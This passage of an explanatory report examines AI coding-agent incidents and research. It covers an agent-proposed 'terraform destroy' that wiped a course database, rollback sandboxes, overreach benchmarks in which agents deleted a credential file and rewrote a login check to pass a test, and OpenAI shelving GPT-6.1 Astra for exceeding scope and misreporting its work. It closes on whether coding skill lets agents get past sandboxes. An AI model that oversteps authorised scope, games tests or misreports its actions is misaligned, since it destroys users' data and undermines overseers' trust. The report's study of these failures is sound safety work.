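1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the courses. Claude had advised keeping them separate.
2. The state file was on an old laptop. Terraform on the new one therefore found an empty list and began to create everything again, until Grigorev stopped it.
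3. Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across in an archive.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the one listing the live course platform.
5. The agent proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a snapshot every night, but the snapshots had disappeared with the database. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had not known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups.

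Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill, and AWS found a snapshot that customers could not see. Making the snapshot available took about a day. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone, and the platform came back online.

Grigorev says that AWS restored everything, but some data may have been lost. The deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so a snapshot from 2 a.m. would lack any homework that students submitted in the 21 hours between. The post gives no row count from before the deletion, so readers can't check whether any submissions are missing.

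The earlier state had been saved, but the command that destroyed the database could also delete every copy that Grigorev could restore. AWS had a hidden copy that neither the agent nor Grigorev could access. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion counts as hard to recover from rather than restorable, because recovery required help that AWS had never promised. PocketOS depended on its provider in the same way.

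The agent's conduct matters less here than in the Replit case. Grigorev had turned off the permission checks, saw the proposal to run "destroy" and did not object, and doesn't blame Claude. But in the interview he recalled telling the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. If the agent had checked the systems listed in the new state file, it would have found the course platform among them.

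### Locks, backups and restore drills

Companies can make each of the three conditions more likely to hold, and no single measure covers them all.

| Safeguard | How it works | Condition it serves | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | The code host refuses to delete the main branch, rewrite its history or accept unreviewed changes | The record stays out of reach, and nobody builds on unreviewed work | A credential with administrator rights |
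| Deletion lock | The cloud service refuses to delete a system until someone removes the lock | The record stays out of reach | An agent that may remove the lock |
| Separate backup | A copy exists outside the system it protects | Someone recorded the earlier state, and the record stays out of reach | A credential that covers both places |
| Restore drill | The company regularly rebuilds the system from its backup | The record is complete and usable | A check that is too shallow |
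| Staged change | The change waits in a holding area until a person accepts it | Nobody acts on the change early | Approval without reading |

Grigorev adopted most of these safeguards after the deletion. Locks in Terraform and AWS now protect the database, although anyone with enough access can turn them off. A nightly job exports the data to separate storage that Terraform does not manage. These exports guard well against another mistaken "destroy" but less well against an agent with full access to the AWS account, because they appear to be in the same account as the database.

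In the nightly restore drill, a program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. This would expose an empty or unreadable backup, but not one in which every invoice is a cent too high. The drill also means the company always has a recent replacement database ready to start.

Terraform can also stage changes. Its "plan" command lists what Terraform would create or delete without making the changes. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands personally, so the agent saves less time than it did before.

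### Undo systems built for agents

Researchers have only recently begun to build undo into agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found that 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer dealt with undoing effects outside the agent's own system.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the cases where the report made clear whether people could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix, for instance with Git. The real share of permanent losses is probably much lower, because people are more likely to publish a disaster than a slip they fixed in a minute. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened, which is a reason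 not to rely on it to start a rollback.

One approach is to run a command first and decide afterwards whether to keep the result. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) saves a snapshot of the agent's container before each command. After the command runs, an approver looks at what it did. If the approver rejects the result, the system discards the container and starts a new one from the snapshot.

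Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, on a similar principle. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept them itself. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can return to any earlier snapshot. Because reading a secret cannot be undone, YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in protected places.

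A test of YoloFS used Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 jobs in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to check code style deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten of the 11 jobs and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job, including a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to spot than they would be among hundreds of files.

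On 112 ordinary file tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%) and needed the user less than half as often. Undo can therefore reduce approval fatigue, since the user reviews one set of results instead of a long series of commands. Other systems add a more noticeable delay. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that saving and restoring files added 14.5% to running time, or about 1.8 seconds per operation.

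Restoring only the files can also leave a system in a state that never existed before. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that running programs keep their current memory when the files beneath them revert to an earlier version, so it saves files and memory together. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment, but keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it.

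None of these snapshots can undo a request that has left the machine. If the agent has started a server at a cloud provider, the undo system has to send another request to shut it down, and no request can undo a sent email. *Shall We Approve?* avoids the problem by disabling the network, which would rule out the library upgrade in the billing job.

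## AI-written code after it is deployed

Undoing a change helps only after someone has noticed a fault, and people often notice faults in accepted code long after the agent has finished. By then the code is running in production, which the agent may never have had access to.

### From merge to execution

Suppose the developer merges the version of the billing fix that drops fractions of a cent. This version passes every test but undercharges for a $10.25 item. The change then reaches customers in five steps.

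1. The merge adds the agent's commit to the main branch.
2. A build server copies the main branch, downloads the packages it needs, runs the tests again and assembles a program that the company's servers can run.
3. The company marks the program as a release, which Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe as compiled code with a version number and a list of changes.
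4. Deployment software installs the release on a few servers and, if errors don't rise, on the rest. Engineers call this trial a canary deployment.
5. The servers start the program under the billing service's own account, with that account's passwords and permissions.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes similar checks at a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. A small fraction of those changes still cause severe incidents. The one-cent undercharge would probably pass a canary deployment because it causes no crashes and customers rarely complain about it.

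The agent's code can do far more in production than the agent could do in its sandbox.

| | The agent during its session | Its code after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | None | Reads and changes live records |
| Contact with customers | None | Sends invoices |
| Network | An approved package registry | Every service that billing uses |
| Oversight | Command logs and permission prompts | Error monitoring |
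| Duration | Perhaps half an hour | Until someone replaces it |

The agent needs no production credential for any of this, because the billing service already has one. Some of the agent's work may also run with extra privileges before release, because any test or build script the agent changed runs on build servers, which often hold the credentials for publishing software.

### Delayed action or approved change

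The undercharging is arguably a delayed action by the agent. The agent chose the faulty line, nobody asked for it, and without it customers would pay the right amount. The delay makes no obvious difference, since a command that an agent schedules for midnight is still the agent's action even if its session ends at noon.

A scheduled command can run without anyone's approval, whereas a developer can refuse to merge an agent's code. After the session, the agent can't steer the merged code, respond to events or stop it. When a programmer's code still sends invoices two years after the programmer left, companies don't usually say that the programmer is sending them. Calling a fault in the code the agent's action could let the people who approved and deployed the code avoid responsibility.

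The objection is convincing about responsibility, because the company chose to run the code and owes its customers correct invoices, whoever wrote it. But a company deciding how much to trust an agent also needs to know how far the agent's choices can affect production. Approval limits that influence only if the reviewer would have caught a bad choice, so approving code that nobody has read limits it very little. The same applies to deliberate sabotage, since an agent that wanted to do harm could write harmful code and leave people to deploy it.

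### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. That was up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic as of May 2026.

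Each company produced its own figure, and the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders' higher public estimate, 90% or more, includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier 90% claim, and the percentage depends partly on whether throwaway scripts are counted.

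*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used a more precise method. The researchers, who work at Google, studied a large unnamed company whose tools recorded the origin of code as developers produced it. Among code with a known origin, the AI share rose from 29% in April 2025 to 69% in March 2026. This share includes short completions that developers accepted while typing, so it doesn't mean that agents working alone wrote 69% of the code.

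The AI-written share of code has been lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and a study, published in January 2026, that put the share at about 29% for American Python functions on GitHub. Both shares may well have risen since.

### More changes, less human review

A company could reach a 75% share by having AI replace human work or by producing much more code, and the second puts more pressure on reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2.

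That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier work and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. The tools were not assigned at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra work did not come from splitting changes into smaller pieces.

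Merge and revert rates stayed roughly flat. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. But a steady merge rate says little about quality if review has become easier to pass, and it had changed a great deal:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in a review | 39% | 21% |
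| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, the company now had roughly 310. On that scale, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers were still active, and the total number of written human reviews rose from about 39 to 65 on the same scale.

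Demirer and colleagues found that AI coding tools increased coding activity much more than software releases. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

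These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues because the two studies measured different stages. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI has not sped up, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people needed later in the process.

The number of releases is a poor guide to how many faults reach users, because one release can contain many changes. A company that stops waiting for human reviewers may release more, but it loses some of the protection they provide against faults.

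People seem to be reviewing code less elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjustment for individual contributors, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or automated tools may now make some of the comments that reviewers used to make.

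Among 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). The share that nobody read may be lower, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

Automated review can make up for some of this. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck and has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. That reviewer is useful on top of human review, but in the company's own retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

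### Security flaws and outages

Comparisons with human-written code have had mixed results. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* reports that CodeRabbit found more issues of every kind in AI pull requests than in human ones, including 1.57 times as many security issues. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it has an interest in finding problems.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found the opposite for security. The study covered 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and searched a subset for security smells, which are patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the code. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) looked for changes that might break other code relying on the program. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared how often projects reverted commits by agents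 and by people.

| Source | Measure | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | Issues per pull request | 10.83 | 6.45 |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a security smell | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Kraishan | Merged pull requests reverted within 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5%, by product | 11.5% |
| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | Patches with a potential breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% |
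| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits reverted, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Commits reverted, OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

None of these studies assigned work at random. Developers may give agents easier or better-defined jobs, which would make the agents look safer. A security smell is only a possible flaw, and a revert shows only that someone noticed a problem and chose to fix it by undoing the change. Differences between products are often larger than the overall difference between AI and people. In Kraishan's data, 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests contained a security smell, about twice the human rate, but its pull requests were also much larger.

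*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* also examined which commit came just before a human bug fix in the same file. Claude Code had written that commit a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This is some evidence against the view that agents introduce more faults, although the measure leaves out faults that people asked an agent to fix.

Tran and colleagues followed code from writing to production. AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, and the ratio was about the same for problems reported by sanitizers, which are tools that check a running program for errors such as misuse of memory. Reviewers also opened 1.92 times as many comment threads that had to be resolved before a merge. Yet AI-written changes were reverted only about 0.9 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that checks and reviewers caught the serious errors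 in time. If so, AI-written code did well in production partly because people spent more effort on it beforehand, and a company that cuts back on review shouldn't expect the same result.

Other widely quoted security figures have no human comparison. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that about 55% of AI-written samples passed its security tests, a rate that had hardly changed in two years. This shows that the models write insecure code, but not that people would do better on the same tasks.

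Researchers at Georgia Tech linked AI-written code to 74 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One of them, Hanqing Zhao, calls this a lower bound in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* and estimates the real number is five to ten times higher. The researchers could not tell whether AI had helped write the code behind the other 50,000 or so entries, so the count does not show AI's share of vulnerabilities.

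Evidence on outages is weaker still. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* traces outages to individual changes but does not separate AI-written changes from human ones. He et al. acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects or incidents. The closest substitute in these studies is the revert rate, which would not reflect an outage that engineers ended by restarting a server or adding a new fix.

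### An illustrative model of live faults

A simple model shows how volume, review and detection combine. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe a real company. Suppose developers submit *n* changes a week, a share *h* of them is harmful, review catches a share *c* of the harmful ones, and the average detection lag, from a fault taking effect to someone noticing it, is *d* days. If the company removes each fault as soon as someone notices it, the average number of live faults is

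*L* = *n* × *h* × (1 − *c*) × *d*/7

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful changes a week (1%) | 2 | 4 |
| Share caught in review | 80% | 60% |
| Harmful changes that reach production each week | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Average detection lag | 10 days | 10 days |
| Average number of live faults | 0.57 | 2.3 |

The number of live faults quadruples because the number of changes doubles and review misses twice the share of faults it did before. If harmful changes arrive independently and at random, the share of time the company has at least one live fault rises from about 44% to about 90%. To get back to an average of 0.57 live faults, the company would have to find faults in 2.5 days instead of 10, or reduce the harmful share of changes from 1% to 0.25%.

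Better AI-written code could therefore offset weaker review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI use at April 2026 levels corresponded to a 1.8-fold rise in pull requests per developer but only a 1.4-fold rise in pull requests that reversed earlier work. This is encouraging if people noticed most faults, but less so if the remaining faults resemble the undercharge, which no customer reports.

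The average lag can also hide the worst cases. Suppose people find nine in ten faults after one day and the rest after 91 days. The average is only 10 days, but at any moment about nine in ten undiscovered faults are ones that take 91 days to find. Faster crash alerts would barely reduce the number of undiscovered faults. For the billing service, a monthly comparison of charges with the price list would probably help more.

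Real lags vary widely. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) includes a case in which code passed text to the command line in a way that could let an attacker run other commands. A human maintainer fixed it three weeks later. One case can't establish an average, but with a three-week lag the busier company in the model would have 4.8 live faults.

### The same fault in many companies

The model assumes that faults are independent, which is less plausible when many companies use the same AI model. Human programmers share habits too, but a single AI model may write similar code for thousands of companies that make similar requests. If it tends to drop fractions of a cent, several billing services may have the same fault.

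Suppose each of 100 companies has a 1% chance of releasing a particular flaw. On average, one company will release it, whether or not the companies' chances are related. If the chances are independent, the probability that ten or more companies release the flaw is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use a model that makes the mistake either everywhere or nowhere, there is a 1% chance that all of them release it. Real companies fall between these extremes because their code, instructions and reviewers differ.

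An attacker who finds such a flaw in one company's product can try it on the others. Engineers who would normally help another company may also be busy with the same flaw at their own.

Several findings suggest that the same kinds of fault recur in AI-written code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security patches often repeat a narrow set of weaknesses, and that maintainers merged many of these patches anyway. In the C++ code that Tran and colleagues studied, two categories accounted for 82% of the excess problems in AI-written code. These were mostly badly organised links between files and unnecessary copying of data, so they are stronger evidence that faults recur than that they are dangerous. Churilov found that models from different companies invented some of the same package names, which suggests that switching supplier would not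 remove every shared fault.

Agents can also spread faults from existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that agents read files in a repository to learn its conventions. If an agent copies an unsafe pattern, the new code becomes another example for the next agent to follow. Companies that build on the same open-source library may pass on the same pattern even if they use different models.

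Having a different AI model review the code should help when the two models miss different faults. Repeated faults are also easier to search for, because one scanning rule can find every copy of a pattern. In a test of 50 functions, Tran and colleagues gave a coding agent feedback on specific recurring problems, and warnings about those problems fell by 11.1%. But improving a model changes only the code it writes afterwards. Each company would still have to find the rounding fault in its own billing service and correct the invoices it had already sent.

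## Agents that do more than they were asked

An agent asked to fix a rounding bug might fix it badly, but it might also do something nobody requested, such as deleting an old branch of the repository. Sandboxes, tests and rollback limit the damage from some unrequested actions, but an agent with restraint doesn't take them.

### What counts as overreach

Overreach is an action outside the scope of a harmless request, taken without an attacker's influence. The scope is the set of actions the user authorised, whether stated or implied. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turn this into a formal test. If *A* is the set of authorised actions, an action *a* is overreach when

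*a* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*a*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*a*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅)

Here *W*(*a*) is everything the action changes, *R*(*a*) is everything it reads, and *S* is a fixed list of sensitive places, such as password files and command histories. An unauthorised change always counts, but an unauthorised read counts only if the file is sensitive.

*A* is the difficult part, because people rarely list everything an agent may do. In the study's main example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder of five files, of which two are rubbish and two are project files. The fifth, ".env.old", looks like rubbish but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. Qu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands.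 Three of the four products, including Claude Code, deleted ".env.old".

Overreach differs from three other problems that can look similar:

| Problem | Example in the billing job |
|---|---|
| Overreach | The agent fixes the rounding and also deletes an old branch nobody mentioned |
| Incompetence | The agent changes the rounding function but gets the rule wrong |
| Prompt injection | The agent deletes the branch because a customer's issue report tells it to |
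| Test gaming | The agent returns the right charge only for the price in the test |

A more skilled agent would get the rounding rule right but might still delete the branch. The problems can overlap. In one run, the user asked Claude Code to make a failing test of an administrator page pass, and it rewrote the login check to admit everyone. The change gamed the test and removed a protection the user had not agreed to give up.

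### Measuring overreach

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios and ran them on 15 combinations of four products and six models, for about 7,500 runs. Experts designed 101 starting scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach, and a program varied their wording, files and traps. A trap is an action that the scenario treats as out of scope, such as deleting ".env.old". Every task could be completed without setting off a trap. The researchers logged the agents' actions, compared the files before and after each run, and counted the run as overreach if it set off at least one trap.

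A test like this can go wrong if the prompt states the scope, because the agent then doesn't have to infer the limits. To measure the effect, the researchers ran Claude Code on 76 tasks with and without the scope stated in the prompt.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the statement | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

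The agents mostly respected limits they had read but were worse at inferring unstated ones. A company that tests agents with careful, explicit prompts may therefore underestimate how often they overreach when busy employees write the requests.

The average effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers had picked the 76 tasks by hand, and a repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 and no statement of scope gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the 500 scenarios, which varied several other features at once, the rate for GLM-4.6 was 14.4% without a statement of scope and 11.8% with an explicit one, a difference that chance could explain. Still, a developer can write "delete only temporary files" in a few seconds, so stating the scope is worthwhile even if it helps only sometimes.

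### Model and harness as sources of restraint

The choice of harness made a larger difference. Three of the models ran in all four products:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

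An agent's restraint depends on its harness as well as its training. The same Claude model overreached in 27.7% of scenarios in one harness and 1.1% in another. The model also matters, but no model did best in every harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overreach rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI, so a company has to test the combination of model and harness it plans to use. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the other products, so its low overreach rates did not come from doing less work.

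Qu and colleagues attribute those low rates to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. This explanation is incomplete, because they had switched off confirmation prompts in all four products. OpenHands may give the model instructions or tools that make it more cautious, but the researchers didn't test which part of the harness mattered. OpenHands also didn't always ask, and while tidying one folder with GLM-4.6, it deleted a file marked "do not delete". In a repeat of the benchmark, OpenHands overreached in 20% of runs on clean-up tasks, compared with 8% for Claude Code, though these tasks made up only 25 of the 500 scenarios.

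The 27.7% figure may be unreliable because the published results for that combination are inconsistent. They list 14 critical violations but imply that about 44 of 500 runs had at least one. Without that combination, the highest rate outside OpenHands is 16.9%, for Gemini CLI on Gemini 2.5 Pro, still well above OpenHands' highest rate of 4.5%.

The scoring rules also flagged some acceptable behaviour. Two people reviewed 50 runs, confirmed 19 of the 25 the rules had flagged, and found no overreach the rules had missed. The false alarms came mainly from one category, and leaving it out would lower the averages for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI by only one to two points. A larger limitation is that every scenario contained a deliberate temptation, and the agents had full access with nobody approving their actions. The results can be used to compare set-ups, but they don't show how often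 agents overreach in ordinary work.

### OpenAI's rules on scope

Developers of AI models also try to train restraint into them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires the model to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval. The product's design can set the scope, as when a user turns on automatic edits in a coding tool, or the model and the user can agree on it before the work starts. The model must not leave the scope even if doing so seems best for the user. If it cannot finish the task within the scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider one.

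OpenAI also wants scopes recorded in a form that software can enforce, with fields for permitted tools and maximum cost. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. These measures would reduce reliance on the model's own restraint.

Other rules are meant to limit the damage if the model misjudges what the user wants. The model should prefer reversible actions and back up data before irreversible ones. In one example, a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. An agent tidying the five-file folder could similarly have moved ".env.old" to a holding folder.

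The agent still has to judge when to ask the user, which is difficult. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The rules also discourage trivial questions, partly because constant confirmations cause approval fatigue. The agent therefore has to recognise that it should ask about ".env.old" but not about a temporary file.

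OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow these rules. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex overreached in 13.8% of scenarios when run in Codex CLI.

### Limits written by users

Users could instead write the limits themselves before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, including buying an airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

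Some participants approved or refused each action. Others decided only on actions that a model had flagged, and unflagged actions went ahead automatically. The remaining participants wrote a policy beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Overreaching actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
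|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model flags actions for the user | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User writes a policy | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The policies reduced the number of prompts but blocked less overreach. After statistical adjustment, the policy group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

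The policies gave little protection because most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. Participants in the policy group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Yan could not determine why this group approved a higher share, but approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation because the group saw fewer prompts.

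An action that the user approves is arguably no longer overreach. Yan measured every action against the original request, but a user may be glad that the assistant offered to call the airport about a flight. All 31 people in the policy group who received that offer accepted it. However, not every approval was a considered change of mind. Participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take certain actions on its own, but when it later asked about 56 such actions, they approved 24.

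The categories were broad, so firm rules could block useful actions along with unwanted ones. A "never" rule for deletion would have blocked one unwanted deletion and two useful ones. But every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked nothing useful, and only 10 of 35 people chose it. They did not know in advance what the assistant would try to do.

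The study used a simulated day with no real money or data at stake, and it excluded the people most likely to use coding agents. Yan also recruited extra people for the policy group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. People found overreaching actions hard to spot, but the model reviewer flagged all seven of them and only three of the required actions. Participants then approved 46% of the overreaching actions, so flagging alone did not prevent overreach.

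### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of how well it followed human instructions and intended goals.

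Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that OpenAI still struggled to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. The same conflict can arise in the billing job when a library download fails. The agent should retry if the cause is a network fault but stop if it is a missing password. Training that mainly rewards finished work could teach an agent to treat both as obstacles to push through.

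Something else may have gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep using the same base model, with further training that rewards the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. These news reports give no failure rates, so it is unclear how far the model fell short.

Tests of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that clearer limits would not prevent every scope failure, because a model also has to be willing to respect the limits it recognises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute was simulating cyberattacks without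 OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary coding.

### What moderate alignment has to include

Moderate alignment requires an agent to keep to its task, which involves more than following the literal request. For jobs like the billing fix or the tidy-up, the agent has to:

- work out limits that the user did not state
- treat a credential it comes across as off limits unless the task authorises its use, which the PocketOS agent failed to do
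- choose a reversible action where possible, and ask first if a mistake could be permanent
- respect a limit even if crossing it seems harmless or helpful
- report anything it did that the user did not request

The agent needs little knowledge or wisdom to meet these requirements, and a careful new employee could meet them all. But an agent that only follows explicit instructions would fail, because a user who asks it to tidy a folder does not mention old credentials. The agent also needs enough judgement to anticipate what the user would object to.

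The harder requirement is doing this almost every time. Suppose a company's agents meet 100 situations as tempting as those in the benchmark, and overreach independently in 1.1% of them, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands. The probability of at least one overreaching action is

1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. At 0.2%, the lowest rate in the study, it is still about 18%. If the agents work on disposable copies, the company can probably accept either rate. If they can delete the only copy of a customer database, even the lower rate is too high.

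## Whether skill at bounded tasks brings the ability to act beyond them

In the overreach benchmark by Qu and colleagues, the agents had full access to their machines, so deleting the wrong file took no special skill. In a strict sandbox, an agent would first have to get past a barrier. Confinement would be most reassuring if an agent that can repair a rounding function usually couldn't get past the barrier. Critics argue that skill at the repair is evidence that the agent could get past it.

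### From debugging to leaving the workspace

The critics' inference runs as follows:

1. Good coding requires an agent to debug, to read unfamiliar systems and to persist when its first attempts fail.
2. The same skills help an agent act outside its workspace, for example by finding a gap in a sandbox.
3. An agent that is useful at coding can therefore probably exceed its task.

The claim about coding is hard to dispute, since even the two-line billing fix requires the agent to find the cause of the extra cent. The claim about shared skills is plausible, because a sandbox is also unfamiliar software that may have faults. But two jobs can use the same skills and differ greatly in difficulty. The conclusion holds only if the level of skill that coding requires is also enough to get past the barrier in question.

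The conclusion is also only about what an agent can do. To exceed its task, an agent needs an opportunity (*O*), such as a flawed service within reach, the inclination (*I*) to use it and the ability (*A*) to succeed:

P(exceeds the task) = P(*O*) × P(*I* | *O*) × P(*A* | *O*, *I*)

The PocketOS deletion took very little ability, because the agent had found a working token and needed only one call. Even a highly capable agent would have no opportunity to act outside a perfectly sealed sandbox. Skill at bounded tasks is mainly evidence of ability, but it can also increase opportunity, since a better agent notices openings that a weaker one overlooks.

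### Whether abilities rise together

If all of a model's abilities depended on one underlying quality, its coding score would predict how well it could get out of a sandbox. Statisticians call such a quality a common factor. In the simplest version, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, *a*ⱼ reflects how easy the test is, *b*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on general ability, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever is specific to that model on that test. The inference from coding to escaping is strong if *b* is large for both and *e* is small.

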